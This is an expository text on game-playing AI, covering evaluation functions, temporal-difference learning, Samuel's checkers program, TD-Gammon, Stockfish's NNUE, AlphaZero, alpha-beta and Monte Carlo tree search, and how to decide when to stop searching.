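The evaluation function applied where a search stops limits how good the search's chosen moves can be. Shannon wrote his function by hand. Programmers have since replaced nearly all of this manual work with machine learning, first for the weights and later for the features.

### From a score in pawns to a chance of winning

Suppose White is a knight up and two pawns down, has one more doubled pawn than Black and has ten more legal moves. Shannon's weighted sum gives

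3 − 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

or an advantage of a pawn and a half. That is enough to rank moves, but nobody can check it directly against results, since games end in wins, draws and losses. A logistic curve converts the score f into an expected result p between 0 and 1, counting a draw as half a win:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−f/4))

The 4 sets the scale, so that a lead of 4 pawns means ten-to-one odds. A lead of 1.5 gives odds of about 2.4 to one, or a p of about 0.70. The curve is steepest near equality, so an extra pawn raises p a good deal in a level position but hardly at all for a player already two queens ahead.

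The right scale for converting a lead in pawns into a chance of winning depends on the players and on how a program counts a pawn. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used a curve from Lichess, a website where people play chess. On that curve, a lead of 3 pawns gives a 75% chance of winning, and a lead of about 6.3 gives ten-to-one odds. But *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Daniel Monroe and the team behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, 2024) puts the chance at over 99% when Stockfish reports a lead of 3.

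To fit the weights, a designer collects positions from finished games, records each result as 1, ½ or 0, and looks for the weights whose predictions match the results best. Statisticians call this logistic regression. One common method takes the positions one at a time and changes each weight by

step size × (result − p) × feature

The exact formula has another constant, which the step size can absorb. If White won from the position above, the error is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. With a step size of 0.01, the knight's weight rises from 3 to 3.003. White won despite being two pawns down, so the pawn's weight falls from 1 to 0.994. One game is weak evidence of a pawn's value, but over many thousands of games the chance effects largely cancel.

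Weights derived from game outcomes have been close to the traditional ones. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, trace Shannon's values of 3 for a knight, 3 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen to the Modenese School of the 18th century. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind derived values of 3.05, 3.33, 5.63 and 9.5 for the same pieces from the results that its self-taught program AlphaZero predicted.

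A piece's value depends on the position, so a formula that values it the same everywhere can't be fixed by better weights. Tang and colleagues measured a piece's value by removing it from the board and recording how much Stockfish's evaluation changed. They did this more than 12 million times, using positions from grandmaster games. A network given only the piece's type, colour and square had an average error of 0.78 pawns. Making this network larger barely helped, but adding a description of the whole board cut the error to 0.65. For example, the network given the whole board valued a black bishop on g7 at 4.5 pawns in a position where White's pawns blocked it and 9.5 in one where it supported an attack, while the simpler network valued it at 5.4 in both.

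### Learning from the next estimate

Fitting to results makes the program wait until the game is over. It also assigns the same result to every position in the game, so a blunder on move 50 counts against a good position on move 20. *Temporal-difference learning* compares each estimate with the next one instead:

new V(s) = V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for state s, s′ is the next state, r is any reward received between them, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. In chess r is zero until the end of the game, and γ can be 1. If the program's estimate was 0.5 before a move and 0.7 after it, a step size of 0.1 gives a new estimate of 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. The delivery robot loses 1 point for each step, so if it estimates 5 points from its present state and 8 from the next, the target is 8 − 1 = 7 and the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (7 − 5) = 5.2.

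Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that researchers call this bootstrapping because one estimate corrects another, and cites Richard Sutton's 1988 work for it. Outside information enters only through rewards. In chess, this happens at the last position, where the game's result replaces the next estimate. The information then spreads slowly to earlier positions. Suppose a game always runs through positions A, B and C to a win, and all three estimates start at 0.5. After the first game, only C has changed, to 0.55. B reaches 0.505 after the second game, and A reaches 0.5005 after the third.

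Sutton's method TD(λ) also passes part of each correction to earlier positions, multiplied by λ for every step back. With λ = 0.7, the first game raises C by 0.05, B by 0.035 and A by about 0.025. Setting λ to 0 gives the slow version again. Setting it to 1 passes every correction back in full, which amounts to fitting the final result.

Estimates can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. A function that gives 0.5 to every position is perfectly consistent until the last move of the game. Rawat also warns that reinforcement learning has no general guarantee of convergence when the program doesn't keep a separate entry for each state, and no chess program could keep an entry for every position.

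### Samuel's checkers program

Almost thirty years before Sutton's paper, Arthur Samuel of IBM built a checkers program on much the same idea. The program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), combined a weighted sum of features with a minimax search. At each turn it compared the score it had given its previous position with the score that a search gave the present one. If the later score was higher, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. The searched score was a useful target because it came from applying the same formula several plies further on, where the formula's flaws do less harm.

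The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and regularly replaced the one that predicted these changes worst. During self-play, one copy adjusted its weights while a second copy kept its own fixed. If the first won, the second adopted its weights. If the first lost three times, the program set that copy's largest weight to zero, in case it was stuck at a local optimum.

Samuel noticed that, because these corrections did not use the result of the game, the program could make its scores agree by relying on features unrelated to playing well, such as the number of squares on the board. He therefore set the weight for being ahead in pieces by hand, kept it fixed, and let the program learn the other weights. He wrote that if the sign of that weight had been reversed, the program would only have learned to give its pieces away more skilfully.

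Learning was fast but erratic. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. By the end, people called the program a "better-than-average player", although it still couldn't win a certain ending with two kings against one. Learning was much steadier in a second series with smaller corrections.

The weighted sum then stopped improving. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel blamed the hand-made list of features and the assumption that their effects add up. He got better play from tables that scored combinations of features, but never found a good way for the program to invent new features. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games against the program by mail and drew one hurried game in person.

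### TD-Gammon

A neural network can form its own features. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that learned backgammon by playing both sides of the game, starting from random weights. A network can't correct one estimate on its own, because all its estimates share the same weights w. TD(λ) therefore changes the weights:

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

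Yₜ is the network's estimate at step t. The sum runs over every position k up to t, and ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

The first games were terrible and lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, while games between people usually last 50 or 60. But after 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features designed by hand. Adding those features to the new network made it much stronger than any previous program. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players in 1991. Version 2.0, which also searched two plies ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session with the former world champion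 Bill Robertie by one point.

Backgammon experts also changed how they played because of TD-Gammon. For about 30 years they had answered certain opening rolls by exposing a piece to try to build a strong point. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, a few top players tried it in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had nearly disappeared.

The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing well between moves often requires finer distinctions. Tesauro's explanation is that the positions a player compares are nearly alike, since all are one move from the same position. The network misjudges them by about the same amount, so the errors cancel in the comparison. An evaluation function used to choose between similar states therefore needs to rank them correctly more than it needs to estimate their values accurately. Accuracy matters when a decision depends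 on the value itself, as when a backgammon player considers doubling the stakes, and Robertie found small errors in those decisions.

Tesauro was cautious about extending the method to other games. In backgammon, dice push the players into a wide range of positions, bring every game to an end even when both sides play at random, and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Chess has no dice, so a program that plays itself can keep exploring the same narrow set of positions. He expected games without dice to need added randomness, for example in the starting positions.

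### A network fast enough for a chess search

Backgammon has several hundred combinations of roll and move at each ply, so TD-Gammon couldn't look far ahead and depended mostly on its evaluation of positions. Chess programs do look far ahead, and spending more time on each evaluation reduces the depth they can reach. If every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by B, a program that runs k times slower loses log k / log B plies. Samuel got B down to 2.6 in checkers by skipping lines that couldn't affect the choice. With that value of B, a program loses about 0.7 of a ply if it runs at half the speed, and about 7 plies if it runs 1,000 times slower.

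An *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE, keeps this computation small. Yu Nasu designed the first one for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* explains the early version that Stockfish adopted. This version encodes the board twice, once from each king's side, with 41,024 inputs per view. Apart from a few unused ones, each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f5", and is 1 if that is true and 0 otherwise. At most 30 inputs in each view can be 1 at once.

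The first layer turns each view into 256 sums. Because the inputs are all 0 or 1, each sum is the total of the weights for the combinations that are true. When White's knight goes from b1 to c3, one combination in each view stops being true and another becomes true. If a sum is 120 and its weights for the knight are 14 on b1 and 20 on c3, the new sum is 120 − 14 + 20 = 126. The program updates every sum this way, without adding up the weights for the other pieces again. A capture needs one more subtraction, and the program recomputes a view's sums from scratch only when that view's king moves. When the search takes a move back, the program reverses the arithmetic.

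Updating the sums takes about a tenth as much computation as adding up the weights of all the pieces again, and that takes about a thousandth as much as multiplying out all 41,024 inputs. The layers after the first can't use this shortcut, so the designers made them tiny, with about 17,500 weights compared with 10.5 million in the first.

Even so, the network cut Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. In August 2020, the Stockfish developers tested the network against the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 fast games. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points (on this chess rating scale, a 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64%). Both versions had the same amount of time, so the gain already accounts for the slower evaluation.

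The network learned to predict the scores that the older Stockfish program had given to millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. This is Samuel's idea on a larger scale. The function learns to predict the result of a search without running it, so the next search can start from better estimates.

### Stockfish's evaluation since 2020

Stockfish 12 was the first release with the network, which accounted for most of its 130-point Elo gain, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The program kept both evaluations for some years. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation and added a second, smaller network to quickly evaluate positions that were easy to decide.

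Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added network inputs for which pieces are under threat and trained the network on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela. It gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17. Stockfish 19, released later that year, gained up to another 44. Its developers added inputs for pairs of pawns, removed redundant threat inputs and used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. They also dropped the small second network, which had been misjudging some of the positions it was meant to save time on. These gains are for whole releases, and version 18 also had a better search, so they can't all be credited to the evaluation.

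Hand-chosen features have therefore returned in a different form. Shannon's formula specified the value of a doubled pawn, whereas the designers of the 2026 networks chose which facts about threats and pawns to use as inputs and let training determine how much those facts were worth.

The trade-off between accuracy and speed still has to be tested. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), an entry in a log of Stockfish test versions, describes a new network that was slightly slower than the old one but won at very long time limits because it evaluated better. A network that suits a long game may not be the best for a fast game. Leela's design favours accuracy much more heavily. In the comparison by cp4space, it evaluated only 40,000 positions a second, with a far larger network and a different kind of search. It was still not far behind Stockfish in April 2026, with a rating of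 3444 to Stockfish's 3652, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

Searching faster does not help when the evaluation is wrong at every position the search can reach. In one game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and the Leela team report that Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as 7 pawns ahead. Its score stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves, and the game was a draw. Searching deeper only reached more positions of the same kind, with the same wrong score. The developers of Stockfish 18 say it evaluates fortresses much better than earlier versions did.

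### Playing chess without an explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues went to the other extreme and tested how well a network could play chess without any search. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They converted the scores to winning percentages, divided the range into 128 bins and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the right bin for each position and move. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected winning percentage.

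The model's blitz rating on Lichess reached 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and memorization doesn't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: ratings from the two groups of players are hard to compare, people resign lost games that programs would continue, and programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

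Predicting a score for every legal move worked better than copying Stockfish's top move. In tests, a smaller network solved 83% of the puzzles when trained to predict scores and 66% when trained to copy the top move. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 scores but only one top move.

Two of the program's failures come from design choices discussed earlier. The network received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The program also had trouble finishing won games. Every forced mate counted as 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the program could switch from one winning plan to another without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues handled this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above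 99%. Samuel had solved the same problem in 1959 by reducing each score slightly for every ply it passed back through the search, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

Search is still necessary. All 15.3 billion training scores came from a searching program, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than that program. In their own tournament, the network was rated 2299 and the Stockfish that produced those scores was rated 2711. Search also helped Leela's evaluation network, which was already strong, raising its rating from 2418 when it simply took the best-looking move to 2858 with a modest search.

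### Look-ahead inside the network

A program without a search procedure can still look ahead if its network has learned to do so internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this happens in Leela's policy network, which gives each legal move a probability. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

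In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then goes to h4 with checkmate. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square. The researchers ran it on this position and on a slightly altered one, then copied the numbers for a single square from the second run into the first. Across the puzzles, doing this for the square White's second move goes to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13% on average. Most other squares had far less effect. If the network had judged the knight move only by how the board looks now, h4 should not have mattered much.

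They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Blocking that connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, seriously hurt the network's performance on more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and do not claim that it happens everywhere. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though the seventh was faint and the strength of the effect varied widely with the type of position. Cruz also found signs that the network considers more than one line. In positions with two winning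 lines, disturbing the squares that mattered to one often made the network switch to the other. Neither study found that the opponent's replies had much direct effect, as they would in a full minimax search, although Cruz detected some information about them.

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network finds and then "forgets", and argues that habits learned in training can override its look-ahead. With an explicit search, a designer can see which lines the program examined and give it more time on a hard decision. A network that runs once per position does the same amount of computation for each, and its designer doesn't set how far ahead it looks.

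## Searching ahead when the rules are known

An agent that has the exact rules can follow any line of play without error, and only time limits how far it looks. Plain minimax spends nearly all of that time on positions that can't affect the choice of move. Two families of search use the time better. Alpha-beta search skips lines once it has proved that they can't affect the choice, while Monte Carlo tree search keeps returning to the lines that have had the best results so far.

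### Alpha-beta search

In Shannon's small tree of three moves with three replies each, the moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White after Black's best replies. Suppose the program has scored all the replies to the first move, so White is sure of +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move scores −7. The second move is worth −7 at most, because Black will choose either this reply or one that is even worse for White, so the program can drop the move without scoring the other two replies. Any reply scoring +1 or less would have been enough to drop it, because the second move could then at best equal the first. If the program also starts with Black's best reply to the third move, it scores five positions instead of nine and makes the same choice as minimax.

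In a deeper tree, the program keeps two bounds as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program stops searching a position once alpha equals or exceeds beta, because one of the players would have avoided that position earlier.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program searched the three moves in the order −7, −6, +1, it would have to score all nine positions, because no reply would be low enough to rule out a move. With the best possible order, the number of final positions falls from wᵈ to

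w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where w is the number of moves in each position, d is the depth in plies, and the brackets round d/2 up and down. With 30 moves and 4 plies, 810,000 positions become 900 + 900 − 1 = 1,799. The first 900 show that White can get the score, which takes one good move at each of White's turns and every reply by Black. The second 900 show that White can't get more, which takes every move by White and one good reply to each. The two sets share one line.

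If alpha-beta search always tries the best move first, it examines roughly the square root of the number of positions in the full tree, so a program can look about twice as deep in the same time. Strong programs come close to this. According to Plaat, the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

### Trying the best moves first

A program can't know the best move before searching, but it can guess well. Many chess programs try captures first. Next they often try "killer" moves, which have just refuted other lines at the same depth. If a pawn can take Black's queen in one line, the same capture will probably work in many similar lines.

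The most useful guesses about which moves are best come from shallower searches. In *iterative deepening*, the program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and each time starts with the moves that came out best in the previous search. The repetition adds little work. In plain minimax with 30 moves per position, the searches to one, two and three plies add 27,930 positions to the 810,000 at four plies, or about 3%. With alpha-beta in perfect order, they add 1,018 to the 1,799, a larger share but far fewer positions than bad ordering would add. The program also has a move ready whenever its time runs out.

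Different move orders often lead to the same position. For example, White can play the d-pawn and then the c-pawn, or the other way round. Programs therefore keep a *transposition table*, which records each position searched, its score, the depth of the search, the best move found, and whether the score is exact or only a bound. If a position comes up again and the stored search was deep enough, the program can reuse the score. If the search was too shallow, the stored move is still a good one to try first. Plaat calculates that a program searching 100,000 positions a second would need 1.8 gigabytes to store everything from a three-minute search, so programs overwrite old entries.

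When moves are well ordered, a program can also save work by scoring the first move and then testing only whether each of the others beats it, instead of finding their exact scores. In experiments with tournament programs, this reduced the number of final positions examined by about 20%.

None of these methods changes the move that a search to a given depth would choose, apart from ties and the effect of reusing scores from deeper searches. Programs get much of their depth from riskier shortcuts. With *late move reductions*, the program searches moves far down its ordered list to a smaller depth, and repeats the search at full depth only if a move turns out better than expected. This can miss a quiet move that starts a deep attack, because the move may look poor in the shallow search. In *null-move pruning*, the program lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the position is still good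 enough to cut off the search, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well. This assumption fails when every legal move makes the position worse, which is rare in the middle of a chess game but common in some endings.

### The horizon effect

A program that searches perfectly to a fixed depth can still throw pieces away. Berliner (1974) named this the *horizon effect* in *Chess as Problem Solving* and gave an example with a three-ply search. White's bishop is under attack, and if it retreats, Black can trap it by advancing a pawn. The program finds this line and scores it as the loss of a bishop.

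It then finds a line that looks better, in which White pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats. These moves use up the three plies. The program finds no capture in the final position that wins the bishop, so it scores the line as the loss of a pawn. On the program's next turn, the bishop is still in danger, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. By Shannon's piece values, White has now lost 1 point for the pawn and 2 in the exchange, and will still lose 3 for the bishop, for a total of 6 instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

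Searching a little deeper doesn't solve the problem, because a longer series of delaying moves can push the loss past the search limit again. Some programs at the time extended their preferred line by two plies to check it. Berliner pointed out that this detects a threat that takes one move but not one that takes two or more.

The effect can also make a program settle for a smaller gain. In another of Berliner's positions, White can force a pawn to queen by first making two quiet bishop moves. A three-ply search can't reach that result, so the program advances the pawn at once, which lets Black give up a knight for it. White is still ahead, but the win is much harder.

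One remedy is to evaluate only quiet positions, as Shannon recommended. At the horizon, a modern program starts a *quiescence search*, which examines only captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves. At each turn, the side to move can accept the current evaluation or capture, and the search ends when neither side gains by capturing. In the earlier example where Black's queen takes a knight on f3, a fixed-depth search stops with White a knight down, at −3. The quiescence search also examines the pawn's capture of the queen and returns +6.

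Berliner's bishop example shows the limits of this remedy. The search in his example already included captures, but it missed the advance that traps the bishop because that move is not a capture. His solution was to apply the same rules in both parts of the search. He built a program, CAPS-II, that let its search end naturally. It regularly searched 10 plies ahead when the best programs searched 5, because it considered only 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average. CAPS-II solved deep tactical problems but missed some problems that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it did not play whole games well.

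The other common remedy is to search forced lines further. A program may add a ply when a king is in check, a piece has just been taken, or one move is far better than all the others. These extensions add little computation because forced lines have few branches. Berliner describes a combination in which White sacrifices the queen, chases the king up the board, and mates 18 plies after the sacrifice. A former world champion found it while playing 20 games at once. The full tree to that depth is too large to search, but Black has so few legal replies that the winning line is easy to follow. But too many extensions can use up all the program's time in a position full of possible captures, so some programs extend by only a fraction of a ply each time.

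### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta needs a fast and reasonably accurate evaluation function, and nobody could write one for the board game Go. Go also has about 200 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in the middle of a chess game. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann tried doing without an evaluation function. His program finished the game many times with random moves, then chose as its next move the one with the best average result. It played poorly, but better than at random.

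In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined this idea with a tree that grows as the search goes on. *Monte Carlo tree search* repeats four steps, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times:

1. Starting from the present position, follow moves already in the tree, using a selection formula, until reaching a position with an untried move.
2. Add the position after one untried move to the tree.
3. Play random moves from there to the end of the game.
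4. Go back along the path, adding one visit to every position and updating its average result.

The selection formula has to weigh moves that have done well against moves the program has hardly tried. Plaat uses slot machines to explain the problem. One machine pays 10 dollars one time in ten, and another pays 1,000 dollars one time in 500. The second is worth twice as much per play, but after 50 plays there is a 90% chance that it has paid nothing. In that case, a player who followed the averages so far would abandon the better machine.

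An early formula, UCT, adds a bonus to each move's average that shrinks as the visits to that move increase. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced it in 2006, proved that the search eventually converges to the minimax value. Later programs also use a policy network, which estimates in advance how likely each move is to be best. They choose the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

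Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the program has made 100 visits, so √N is 10. Results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
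|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.5 × 0.4 × 10 / 21 = 0.29 | 0.79 |

The program explores B next, although A has the better average and the higher probability. If B's average stayed at 0.50, the program would visit B 18 times in a row before returning to A. If those visits went well, B's average would rise and B would get even more visits. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the best average, because a high average from a few visits may be luck.

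The best value of c depends on how long the search can run. Plaat describes experiments that used this kind of search, with the UCT formula, to shorten a large algebraic expression. The best results came with c at about 0.4 for 300 repetitions and between 0.7 and 1.2 for 3,000. Lower values often left the search stuck with a mediocre solution, while higher ones divided the repetitions among too many options.

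### AlphaZero

Monte Carlo tree search took Go programs from weak to strong amateur level within a few years, and then progress slowed. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks and beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which needed no human games. AlphaZero is given the rules, starts with random play and uses a single network. For each position, the network gives a probability for every move and a value v, its estimate of the result. The value replaces the random playout in the third step of the search.

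AlphaZero plays against itself, using a search to choose every move. It records the share of visits each move received and the result of the game, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then changes the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is a move's share of the visits, p is the probability the network gave it, and the sum runs over the moves. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The first part pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the probabilities towards the choices of the search. In the example above, the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the search visited them 80 and 20 times, so training moves the probabilities towards 0.8 and 0.2. The next search starts from better guesses and produces better games to learn from. Samuel's checkers program had already used search to improve its evaluation, but AlphaZero also learns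 which moves to search.

The team used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish in chess. In a 100-game match at a minute a move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program trained for three days, by 60 wins to 40.

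AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. The programs also had different evaluations and ran on different hardware, so the match did not isolate the effect of the search method. Critics objected to the fixed minute per move and to Stockfish's small transposition table. In 2018 the team published a longer match in *Science*, with tournament time limits and more memory for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, so the first result did not depend on those settings.

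### Choosing between the two

Monte Carlo tree search is weak in games where a single reply can decide the game, because it averages results. In Shannon's sample game, White's knight move to c3 lets Black give mate by taking on f2 with the queen or the bishop. If the program tries each of Black's 43 legal replies once and wins half the games after the 41 that don't give mate, the knight move's average is 0.48, while its minimax value is 0. With more visits, the selection formula concentrates on the mating replies and the average falls, but the search can take much longer to find a trap that needs several exact moves.

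Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied *shallow traps*, in which one bad move lets the opponent force a win within a few plies. They found that traps are common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but rare in Go. Minimax found the traps, while a search based on UCT missed them and spent much of its time searching far deeper than it needed to. A good policy network helps by directing visits to dangerous replies, though it can also assign a very low probability to the one reply that matters.

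Evaluation speed also affects the choice of search. Alpha-beta evaluates a great many positions, so it suits a fast evaluation function. A large network that takes a thousand times longer needs a search that picks its positions carefully, as Monte Carlo tree search does using the network's probabilities. Monte Carlo tree search also works when there are hundreds of actions, or when the designer has no evaluation function and can only simulate to the end.

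Deep Blue is the best-known example of the value of fast search. *Deep Blue* (Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2002) reports that the machine had 480 special chess chips and averaged about 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match with Kasparov. With 30 moves per position, a machine 1,000 times faster can search two plies deeper with plain minimax and about four plies deeper with alpha-beta at its best. Deep Blue's strength also came from its detailed evaluation function and from extending its search along forced lines. The Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero searched just over half as many positions a second as Deep Blue but was much stronger, because of twenty years of work on choosing which lines to search and on evaluating them.

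In chess, alpha-beta is ahead again. In the April 2026 ratings in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Stockfish, which still uses alpha-beta, is 208 points above Leela, which follows AlphaZero's design. With that lead, Stockfish would be expected to score about 77% in a match between them. Ratings compare whole programs, so we can't tell from them how much of the lead comes from the search. Both programs are far stronger than any human player. A designer with a new problem will learn more from the problem's traps, its number of actions and the computation each evaluation needs than from the chess ratings.

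Both families rely on the exact rules. AlphaZero uses them to work out the position after every move it searches, whereas its successor MuZero uses a learned model. Both families also depend on more search generally leading to better choices, which holds in chess but fails in some artificial games.

### When to stop thinking

A chess program playing on a clock must divide its time among its moves, and a robot that stands still while it plans delays its work. More search is worthwhile only if it might change the choice and the expected improvement outweighs the harm from the delay.

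Suppose the delivery robot has found a route worth 6 points. Another route looks worth 4.5, but the robot could calculate its value more precisely. There is a 25% chance that the calculation would show the route to be worth 9, and otherwise it would show 3. The calculation takes as long as one step, so it lowers the robot's score by 1 point. If the answer is 9, the robot gains 3 by switching, and if it is 3, the robot keeps its first route. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 point lost, so the robot should set off. If the chance of a 9 were 40%, the benefit would be 1.2 and the calculation would be worth making. If the second route could never be worth more than 6, the calculation would be useless however much the robot learned from it.

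Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a method for controlling search in the late 1980s. For a computation about a move other than the present best one, the expected benefit is

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

where α is the value of the present best move and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's value after the computation. A similar formula covers computations about the present best move, which help if they show that it is worse than the second best. The program keeps carrying out the computation with the highest benefit minus cost. When none has a positive net value, it stops and plays the best move.

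Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, applied the method to single positions in the board game Othello. The program won six of eight games against an alpha-beta search six plies deep that used the same evaluation function. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games are too few to measure playing strength. The position counts also leave out the time spent deciding what to examine, though that overhead would have to be large to cancel a 60-fold difference.

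The formula is hard to evaluate during a search because a change at the bottom of the tree affects the choice only after passing through every maximum and minimum on the way up. Russell's program had to approximate the result. Considering one step at a time can also stop the search too soon. If no single step could make a different move look best but two steps together could, each step has a value of zero and the program never takes the first.

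Planning several computations together avoids that mistake but is much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3, copper 2 and nothing 0, while not digging is worth 1. The chance of finding gold is 1/8, and the chances of finding silver and copper are 1/2 each. The robot has 5 units of time. Testing for silver takes 3 units, and testing for gold or copper takes 2. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15.

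The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, because the result of a copper test could no longer change its choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without any tests. Because the second test depends on the result of the first, the robot has to compare whole plans, not just lists of tests.

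With three sites, this is easy to work out. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that in general even choosing the first test is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. This holds even when each action allows only one test with two possible results. Part of the difficulty is that tests of different lengths and values must fit into a fixed amount of time, like items in a bag with a weight limit. An agent that tried to plan its thinking perfectly could therefore spend more time planning than the plan saved.

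Chess programs use rough rules to decide how long to search. They give each move a share of the remaining time, play immediately if there is only one legal move, and often stop early if the same move has stayed best through several rounds of iterative deepening. They search longer if the preferred move keeps changing or its score suddenly drops, because further search is then more likely to change the choice.

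## Predicting what other agents will choose

Minimax suits chess because the two players want opposite results. On a road, other drivers mostly want to reach their destinations without a crash, so their aims only partly match an autonomous car's objective. The car's designer therefore has to choose an opponent model, and that choice can change the car's action even if the objective and the search stay the same.

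### Worst cases and averages

Suppose a car can either merge in front of another driver or wait for a later gap. Merging is worth 10 if the driver yields and −20 if not, and waiting is worth 2. A car using minimax compares the worst outcomes, −20 and 2, and waits. It would still wait if only one driver in a million refused to yield, so it might never join a busy road.

*Expectimax* replaces the minimum over the replies with an average, weighted by how likely each reply is. If the driver yields with probability p, merging is worth

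10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Merging has a higher expected score than waiting, which scores 2 points, when p is above 22/30, or about 0.73. Backgammon programs average over dice rolls in the same way, but they can use the exact probability of each roll. A car has only an estimate of p, and a small error can reverse the decision. If the estimate is 0.8, the car calculates an expected score of 4 points for merging. If p is really 0.7, the expected score is only 1 point, and waiting is better.

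Averaging over replies also makes the search slower. High-scoring replies can make up for a low-scoring one, so alpha-beta can drop a move early only if the highest and lowest possible scores are known.

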